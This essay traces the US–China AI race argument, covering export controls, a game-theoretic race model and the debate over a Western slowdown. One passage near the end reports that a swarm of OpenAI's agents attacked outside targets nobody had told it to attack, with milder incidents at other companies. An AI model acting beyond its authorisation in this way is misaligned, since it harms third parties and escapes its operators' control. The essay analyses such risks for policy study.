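The first systematic criticism of the race argument appeared in February 2018, six months before Congress created the commission. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge University researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. The paper shared a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics.

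They argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Decisions about a powerful technology need time and the agreement of many people, and a government that thinks it is in a race will see both as delay. Such talk also makes it harder for researchers in different countries to work together, because they come to see each other as opponents. People who hear that a rival is racing may also start to race.

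If a real race follows, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, since a competitor might use the time they spend testing to get ahead. A race also raises the risk of conflict. Winning brings a separate danger if it gives one group a decisive strategic advantage. The two researchers suggested that governments and scientists instead describe AI as a shared project from which all countries could gain.

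Race talk could already do harm in 2018, when China was well behind, because that harm did not depend on how strong China was. Corner-cutting is more tempting when the competitors are close, but early race talk could have brought that danger nearer by persuading both governments to spend more. This argument was not based on measurement. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announced goals.

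Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding made a more practical case that November, in the same essay in which they criticised Kai-Fu Lee. They warned that a return to Cold War thinking could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or to spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. They did not want the United States to stop competing, and they supported more money for basic research and measures against the illicit transfer of technology. But they argued that exaggerating China's strength made people see AI as a zero-sum contest. Dean Garfield, who led a large technology trade group, had also called fears of a Chinese lead "grounded in hysteria".

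In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that falling behind in military AI was a smaller danger for each country than rushing to use unsafe systems. The Intercept argued that nobody had explained what it would mean to beat China, and that in a technology that helped governments watch their citizens, "Second place sounds more than fine." That is a reasonable answer about surveillance, but it doesn't address military uses, where second place could be dangerous.

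AI Now's annual report for 2019, published that December, found that the loudest voices in the race debate came from the technology industry and the defence establishment, and that talk of a race helped them win support for more AI and resist slower development and stronger rules. Meredith Whittaker, one of the institute's founders, called the China story "a really convenient narrative" in a comment that AI Now reproduced.

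The institute's 2023 essay came with a timeline meant to show how the race argument had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an established position in government. Its clearest example is the move from the commission to Schmidt's private group, which kept the same leaders and stated goals. The timeline is good evidence that institutions formed around the idea, but weaker evidence that company interests were the cause, because Pentagon planners had been worried about Chinese military power since 2014, before the argument was useful to Facebook.

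### Allison's reply

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who studies conflict between rising and established powers, thought the critics underestimated China. In August 2020, he and Schmidt argued in Project Syndicate's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI. They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years and China to pass it soon after.

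As evidence, Allison and Schmidt cited a 2018 international face recognition contest in which Chinese teams took the top five places. The speech company iFlytek had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri, and regularly beat American teams in competitions held in English. China was graduating about 185,000 computer scientists a year, and the United States about 65,000. They also cited the Allen Institute for AI's forecasts of highly cited papers, which proved about right.

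Some of their other indicators had little to do with AI, such as Huawei's sales of telephone equipment, DJI's 70 percent share of the world drone market, and China's 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. "Full-spectrum" was also too strong by their own account, because they expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for a decade. They played down that weakness, writing, "In AI, brain power matters more than computing power," but GPT-3, released three months earlier, owed much of its success to computing power.

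Their essay also contains a better test, similar to Kai-Fu Lee's distinction between discovery and implementation. They wrote that new breakthroughs would favour the United States, and that large language models were such a breakthrough.

Because Schmidt co-wrote the essay, it also can't count as independent support for the commission he was chairing. He and Allison listed the prospect of antitrust action against "America's national champions" as one of the American weaknesses. Two months later the Justice Department sued Google, which Schmidt had once run.

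The main reply to the critics does not depend on Schmidt's interests or on China being a full peer in 2020. Allison and Schmidt argued that most Americans thought their country's lead was unassailable, and that the trend in research showed it was not. The commission added that many of the remedies were slow. It takes years to build a chip factory or train a researcher, so a government that waited for China to catch up would start too late. This is a strong argument for building chip factories and funding research. It gives much less support to Facebook's case against a break-up, which would have needed evidence about what large companies contribute to AI and what smaller ones could do in their place.

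Allison and Schmidt were also closer to the critics than their paper's title suggests. They were uneasy about an unconstrained race and found nothing in AI like the nuclear stalemate that had made the Cold War more stable. They wanted Washington and Beijing to explore limits together while competing, much as Apple buys parts from Samsung, its main rival in smartphones.

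## Chip export controls and the race to general AI, 2021 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the best American AI chips and from much of the equipment used to make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. The officials behind these export controls had started work in early 2021, when few people in Washington paid much attention to language models. Since then two administrations have used the race with China to justify different policies, first withholding chips and later allowing some sales.

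### What the October 2022 rules restricted

Sellers now needed a licence to help China get computing power, whether by buying advanced chips, assembling them into supercomputers or making its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the threshold for factories making processors in China as 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Officials would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories and would decide case by case for those of multinational companies. Americans also needed a licence to help a factory in China make advanced chips.

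Restricting exports of Nvidia's chips posed a legal problem because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The first Trump administration had the same problem in 2019, when it barred sales to Huawei and suppliers replied that their goods weren't shipped from the United States. In 2020 it turned to the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. Biden's staff applied that rule to AI chips for all of China, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. They wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to enter full production.

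Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind the rules three weeks earlier, in a speech on 16 September to Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, the private successor to the security commission. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department quoted that line when it briefed the public on the new rules in October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

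The old standard suited AI poorly because a developer can link many older chips together and, with enough of them and enough electricity, match a smaller number of new ones. Officials explained to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), for its study of Biden's China policy, that a two-generation lead would therefore not stop a rich state from training a large model. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), also thought the standard was out of date. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said it had become popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great rival preparing to fight it.

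### The reasons officials gave

The government publicly justified the controls by citing weapons and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, said that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary, added that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", the goal of the July 2017 plan. The bureau's announcement mentions neither AGI nor language models.

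The policy's designers have since described a wider purpose. Chhabra said in September 2025 that the future of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that nuclear modelling was easiest for people to understand. He said nuclear modelling was a real use of the chips, but too small for export controls to affect much. The government had therefore led with the reason that was easiest to explain rather than the one that best justified rules of this size.

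Ben Buchanan, another White House adviser, put it differently in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, saying that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" and that everything in the military justification was true. But he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times, in an exchange quoted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. The two statements are compatible, since someone can expect AGI and still think the controls would be worthwhile without it.

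The Carnegie Endowment goes further and reports that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential for winning the race to AGI. Its researchers spoke to the officials after talk of AGI had become common in Washington, so some officials may have read later concerns back into 2022. Helen Toner, who had co-written the 2018 essay against exaggerating China's strength, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the restrictions. She thought that hostility to China was one of the few things politicians agreed on, so they could support a measure that hurt China without saying what it was supposed to achieve.

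### Acting before ChatGPT

Buchanan's confidence came from two developments in 2020. A paper by Dario Amodei and others, who later founded Anthropic, described scaling laws, which show that language models improve in a regular way with more computing power. GPT-3 then showed that a large investment in computing power could produce a much more capable model. Even so, Buchanan admits that when he joined the White House in 2021, he could not prove that AI would matter so much for national security.

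The NSC's technology staff assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. The published scaling laws describe slower growth, because each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. But they still supported the view that a developer short of chips would fall behind.

The forecast about computing power was good. The evidence of a close race with China was much weaker, since the best Chinese language models were about two years behind the American ones and their developers mostly relied on Nvidia. Supporters of the controls saw this as a reason to act, because a chip embargo only works against a country that can't make its own chips. If Washington had waited for Chinese models to catch up, Chinese chips might have caught up too. That December, *The Right Time For Chip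 Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) argued that the administration had got the timing right, despite some flaws in the rules.

Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, dates a new era of US–China competition to the chip export controls and ChatGPT together. But Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so public excitement about ChatGPT cannot explain them.

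### Who prepared the controls

Gregory Allen, the analyst who in 2017 had thought Chinese dominance likely, told The Wire China that the two institutions outside government that had influenced the policy most were the security commission and Georgetown's CSET. Chris McGuire led research at the commission. At CSET, Buchanan, Chhabra and Saif Khan had written in favour of controlling chips and chip-making equipment. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had also sat on the commission. By 2021 all five were working for Biden, and that summer the NSC's senior members approved an internal strategy paper that set out their approach.

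The Treasury resisted the controls because it thought China would catch up anyway, and that having American technology inside Chinese systems would give Washington leverage in later negotiations. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was sympathetic to this view. Biden, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy sided with the NSC, but the argument delayed the rules by most of a year. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after a visit by the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, "enabled us to pull the trigger".

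Critics have focused on who paid for the ideas. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that let Georgetown keep paying Buchanan's salary, which the government then reimbursed.

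In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy "from the inside". Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

These documents show who funded an institution, but they do not show that donors chose the policy. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Trump's officials had also already restricted Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and had pressed the Dutch government to limit sales by ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines. This history counts against the idea that donors simply captured the policy. The money probably mattered most because it gave a few specialists time to work out a detailed plan before they entered government, where few people knew much about chips.

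Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds, adds the research institute RAND to the list of influences. RAND's influence, if any, came mainly after the first controls. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift in April 2023 and another that October, of $10.5 million, for Matheny to spend as RAND's new head. Open Philanthropy also paid for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. It told Politico that it took no active part in choosing or placing them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

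### The argument for racing to AGI

After ChatGPT, senior officials worried more about AGI. In October 2024, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan presented the government's first national security strategy for AI and said AI was advancing "more rapidly than we've seen with other technologies" (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). By then, two widely read essays had made the full case for a race to AGI.

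Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the main steps of his argument. He called the arrival of AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that progress would then become sudden because AI would take over AI research, so "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He expected whoever got there first to dominate, with a military advantage that would hold "even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China, which he thought would require investing about a trillion dollars in computing and energy.

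Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do, but it reaches a similar conclusion about China. He proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for supporting democracy. Countries that refused would face the group's military superiority. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

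The argument fails if any step is wrong, so the usual doubts about sudden progress and nuclear deterrence apply to both essays. The case for chip controls depends especially on AGI being near. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, sees "next to no likelihood" of stopping China from eventually making its own advanced chips. He thinks the controls delay this by a few years, which matters because AI may transform the economy and warfare in that time. If AGI is decades away, China will have its own advanced chips by then.

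The argument was also weak on what China was doing. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI", so by his own account China had not yet mobilised. He could answer, as Allen did in 2017, that the United States would be too late if it waited for China to mobilise. That is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it does not show that the two countries were already racing.

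The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that belief in a decisive advantage is dangerous. Nobody will be sure how close a rival is to AGI, and a government that fears it is about to lose everything might attack the other side's data centres. Beijing might even move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were nearing AGI with chips made there. This is the most severe form of security dilemma, and it can arise whenever leaders believe AGI is possible, even if it isn't. The essay also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a US–China race could create a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

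Both essayists had a financial interest in the policies they supported. Soon after publishing, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests in chips, energy and data centres. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. These interests don't make their reasoning wrong, and Aschenbrenner may simply have invested in what he already believed.

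### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its first recommendation to Congress a programme like the Manhattan Project for the race to AGI. The commission also asked for long-term government contracts with AI and data centre companies. It wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other orders.

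The recommendation defines AGI but gives no evidence that China was trying to build it. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, made this his main criticism in an article that month, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He also argued that the commission might provoke the Chinese race to AGI that it claimed was under way. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing, was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. He later became an under secretary of state.

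The available evidence supports Lovely's criticism. The commission's chapter on emerging technologies describes real Chinese strengths, but being strong in AI doesn't mean China has a state programme to build AGI. Such a programme would probably have to pool the country's scarce chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do that.

The commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project can support either side. The project began partly out of fear of a German bomb, but the German programme turned out to be small and far from success. A defender of the commission would say Washington was right not to wait for proof, while a critic would say the United States misjudged its rival, built the weapon anyway, and soon faced another race.

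### Exporting American AI

The second Trump administration still described AI as a race, but it now aimed to spread American technology abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American chips, models and applications to become the "gold standard for AI worldwide", and offered them to any country willing to join an American alliance. On paper, the plan also kept the restrictions on China, recommending that the US deny advanced computing power to foreign adversaries and tighten controls on chip-making equipment.

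The two parts of the plan conflict less if AGI isn't imminent, and several of Trump's advisers thought it wasn't. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction and considered it "effectively proven wrong". If the race won't soon end in AGI, delaying Chinese models by a few years matters less and chip sales matter more. David Sacks had applied the same thinking to the rest of the world in May, when he wrote that winning the race required scrapping Biden's "AI diffusion rule". Biden's administration had issued the rule in his last days in office to limit AI chip sales to most countries, so that the chips could not reach China indirectly.

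The Wire China's account and David Feith's Senate testimony in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) describe the main changes since 2022. Feith led technology policy on Trump's National Security Council until Trump dismissed him in April 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bans the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | Restricts the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and more chip-making equipment |
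| January 2025 | Biden issues the AI diffusion rule |
| April 2025 | Trump blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| May 2025 | Trump drops the diffusion rule |
| July and August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales and agrees a 15 percent cut of the revenue for the government |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 |
| May 2026 | Commerce says that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence for the best chips |

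The last of these closed a gap that the Trump administration had created. Biden had moved the restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries abroad into the diffusion rule, and when Trump's officials stopped enforcing that rule, they did not restore the restrictions. For months, according to Feith, Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy Nvidia's newest chips, called Blackwells, even though Trump had repeatedly said China would not get them.

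The controls also became a subject of bargaining between the two governments. In 2023 Chinese officials asked Raimondo to relax them, and she told reporters, "of course, I said no. We don't negotiate on matters of national security" (Fortune, 2023). In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronics. It lifted the restriction in July when Beijing resumed some sales. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Action Plan, thought the controls were about economic competition. He told The Wire China that it was "a nice lie" that they had ever been about the Chinese military.

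In 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that limited foreign access to one of the company's models, McGuire told ChinaTalk. The department was using export controls on an American model while allowing the sale of chips that would help China build its own. A government can defend both decisions as ways to win the race, since the first protects its lead in models and the second protects its share of the chip market. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* concluded that by September 2025 people could use the race "to support almost any position".

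### Should American companies sell China chips?

Supporters of the controls start from China's lag in chips. The best Chinese AI chips were about five years behind the leading ones in December 2024, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). In June 2026 Feith cited estimates that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity that year as the United States. They argue that China has the engineers, electricity and money, so selling it chips would supply what it lacks. Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country".

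They also reject the idea that sales would keep China dependent. Chhabra says China usually buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes the foreign supplier out. Feith notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls to provoke it. These cases show that China doesn't need an embargo to pursue self-reliance, but an embargo could still make a difference, because Huawei gains customers when Nvidia can't sell to them.

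The case for selling chips to China repeats the Treasury's old argument and adds commercial interests. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark was poorly received in China, where the opium trade is remembered. Officials told developers not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned all purchases of Nvidia's chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

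Nvidia says the controls cost American taxpayers billions of dollars and "enriched Huawei". Steinfeld (2025) warns in *CHIPS, China, and Choke Points* that the measures could undermine their own security goals and devastate the American chip industry. Nvidia's sales show little sign of devastation so far. Its revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia has mostly lost potential sales, and the stronger worry is what Huawei will do with the market Nvidia gives up.

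Phenomenal World also presents the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, as a dilemma for supporters of the controls. Either DeepSeek did without American chips, so the chips aren't essential, or it got them anyway, so the controls don't work. This leaves out a third possibility, that DeepSeek had some good American chips and would have done better with more. Chhabra makes that argument when he asks where China would be today without the controls, which is a fair question, though its answer can't be observed.

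The critics have the stronger argument on one point about military use. An army needs relatively few chips to design weapons, so a ban on mass sales is a clumsy way to stop it from doing so. The Cairo Review also points out that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies. Chhabra replies that those companies can't refuse to help the security services, and that a firm already selling cloud computing to the services will sell them AI too. If so, the military benefit depends on how good China's commercial AI becomes, and limiting that benefit means limiting the whole industry. That would be a much larger aim than the one officials announced in October 2022.

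Smuggling weakens the controls. Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. He takes the demand for smuggled chips as proof that the controls hurt China, and he wants stricter enforcement. The same figure also means that the controls had kept much less computing power out of China than the rules suggest.

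Neither side's theory fits the H200 very well. Trump allowed the sales in December 2025, but as of April 2026 none of the chips had arrived. Feith suggests that some in Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, while others were waiting for better chips or getting them by other routes. The Chinese government's refusal of the H200 suggests that it was not addicted to those chips, which weakens Lutnick's argument, and that it did not expect them to decide the race.

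## The China argument against a slowdown agreed among Western developers

Western developers, meaning the leading AI companies of the United States and Britain, have mostly raced one another. In their early documents they worried far more about Google or DeepMind than about any Chinese company. But a common objection to proposals that these companies slow down together is that China would win. This objection has come up in every large American dispute about slowing or regulating advanced AI since March 2023.

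### Whom the developers were racing

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The email does not mention China. OpenAI launched that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

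Two years later, the founders still had the same rival in mind. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and told him that they feared it too. That same year, Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials about a different rival, a Chinese AGI project.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it was worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter names no company or country, so in principle a Chinese project could qualify. But OpenAI would itself decide which projects were safety-conscious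 enough, which made the promise easy to avoid.

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of competition making a company less cautious. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had held it back from general release, partly to protect its reputation. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The next month the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews through a "green lane". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The Chinese company Baidu did not show its chatbot until March.

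Anthropic, founded by people worried about OpenAI's direction, made a similar case to investors. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch quoted in April 2023, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

None of this proves that the companies were insincere when they later talked about China, since companies watch their closest competitor, and for years that was another Western company. But a slowdown agreed among them would have removed the competition they were responding to.

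### A model of racing teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

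A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader ends up with a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

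Suppose team A has a capability of 2.0, team B has 1.7, and enmity is 0.6. A's lead is 0.3, so its safety is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A's score is then 1.5. To beat A, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would have an expected value of less than 0.2. If B lets A win, it has a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.4, for an expected value of 0.2, so B gains nothing by reducing its safety to win.

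A would like to be safer, but that would let B win. If A raised its safety to 0.6, its score would fall to 1.4, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.3. B would prefer that to losing, which would then be worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Adding a distant third team, C, with a capability of 1.5, makes no difference as long as A and B race each other, because C could match A's score only by giving up safety altogether. C matters if A and B agree to act as one team with A's capability. It is then their nearest rival, and the gap in capability between the combined team and C limits how careful the combined team can be.

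| C's capability | Gap to A and B | Safety A and B can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 50% |

An agreement between two Western developers to slow down is worth a great deal while China is far behind, but worth nothing once China has caught up with the less advanced of the two. While China is far behind, it therefore limits how much the two can slow down together, but gives them no reason to keep racing each other.

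The follower's enmity matters as much as its distance behind the leader. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave every team the same level of enmity, but the calculation depends only on the follower's. If C came to see a victory by A and B as no better than a disaster, its enmity would rise to 1. With C's capability at 1.5, the safety that A and B could maintain would then fall from 0.83 back to 0.5, cancelling the whole benefit of their agreement even though nobody's capability had changed.

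The three researchers also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and so, more surprisingly, can better information about who is ahead. Their model leaves out a lot, including that real developers release many AI systems, share markets and sometimes earn more by being safe, because customers want reliable products. Nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is still useful for identifying the facts that matter, which are how close the nearest outsider is, how much it fears losing and how much extra time improves safety.

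### "If we slow down, China will win"

The argument assumes that China wants to build the same systems as Western developers, that it is close behind them, that a Western slowdown would let it overtake, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of carrying on. The conclusion depends on all four premises, and their strength differed between 2023 and 2026.

The first premise had some support in 2023. That April the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, told officials to attach importance to developing AGI and to guarding against its risks. DeepSeek, founded the same year, made AGI its stated goal. But Transformer points out that the official Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". That term suggests broad usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people.

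By 2026 Beijing had still not committed to a race for AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba want to build AGI, but with far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer adds that several leading Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models are the way to reach AGI.

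The best reply is that the Chinese government's intentions matter less than what Chinese companies build. No American government planned GPT-3, and a model that writes excellent code or finds security flaws is valuable to a state whatever its makers call it. So the premise is reasonable if "the same systems" means the best commercial models, but weak if it means a state programme to reach AGI first.

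The second premise was false in 2023 but had become true by 2026. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese language models were well behind and depended heavily on American research, so the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. Baidu had presented its chatbot through recorded demonstrations and did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after government approval. China's rapid rise in highly cited papers was already a reason to expect the gap to narrow, as it later did. Asia Society has estimated the gap at two to three months, compared with two years in late 2022.

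The third premise depends on the length of the Western lead. If Western developers had stopped for six months in 2023 while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a two-year lead would have shrunk to eighteen months, but a lead of two or three months would have left Western developers three or four months behind.

That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast with nobody to follow. They have learned a great deal from American work, including models that Meta released openly, and a pause would have given them less new work to learn from. American companies would also have kept their much larger stock of chips, so they could have resumed with more computing power than their rivals. But a follower with good researchers can make its own discoveries, and it relies less on copying as it catches up.

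A different objection to the pause proposed in 2023 is that it would have been wasted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, by the time Western developers could have made good use of a pause, they could no longer take one without risking their lead over China. But some useful work did not need advanced models. Companies could have improved their security and set up outside testing, and governments could have started to work out with China how each side would check that the other had slowed down.

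The fourth premise rests mainly on the nature of the Chinese government, which detained large numbers of Uyghurs and threatens Taiwan. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Chinese projects would take risks with poorly controlled AI "that US companies are carefully preventing". He thinks that even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

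Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the rest of the argument is more asserted than demonstrated. He argues that a lead on a test of AI models does not produce drones, which also need minerals, factories and trained crews. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey Beijing. That objection is too strong, since Amodei discusses both possibilities. Amodei's argument is weaker where he trusts Americans to be careful. He wrote the essay partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets nobody had told it to attack, and he says that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

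Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, objects to the structure of the argument. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), she pointed out that in a classic arms race each side does better by building weapons, whatever the other side does. This no longer holds if the weapon may kill its owner, because the winner might only be the first to reach disaster. A country could then be better off stopping even if its rival did not. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared AI developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to run because someone else might.

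She also questioned the word "we", because an American company, its safety researchers and the US government have different interests and options. A researcher who thinks the technology is dangerous doesn't have to treat AI as a military contest. She argued that people have held back from valuable technologies before, and that Chinese researchers and officials have the same reason as anyone else to fear a system that nobody can control.

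Some invented numbers can illustrate where Grace and her opponents disagree. Suppose that racing gives the United States a 95 percent chance of leading and a 60 percent chance that its AI is safe, while slowing down gives it a 70 percent chance of leading and a 90 percent chance of safety. Suppose too that a Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe. Racing then ends well 57 percent of the time and slowing down 63 percent. But if racing reduced the chance of safety only to 80 percent, it would end well 76 percent of the time and would be the better choice. So even someone who dreads a Chinese lead needs to know how much safety the extra time would add. The best answer to Grace is that it might add very little, because a careless rival could cause a catastrophe anyway.

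### What safety rules would cost

Most actual proposals would require much less than a pause. In 2025 Scott Alexander tried to estimate their cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The leading bills would make the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

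Alexander estimated that two nonprofits doing similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, and he assumed a large company would spend $25 million. That is at most 0.1 percent of the cost of training a future model, GPT-6, based on a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion. People who worked at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He added 1 percent for stricter rules that might come later, such as outside audits.

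He put the American lead in computing power at about ten to one, so a 2 percent loss would reduce it to 9.8 to one. He also estimated that a tenfold lead was worth one to two years. If the lead in time shrinks with the logarithm of the lead in computing power, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

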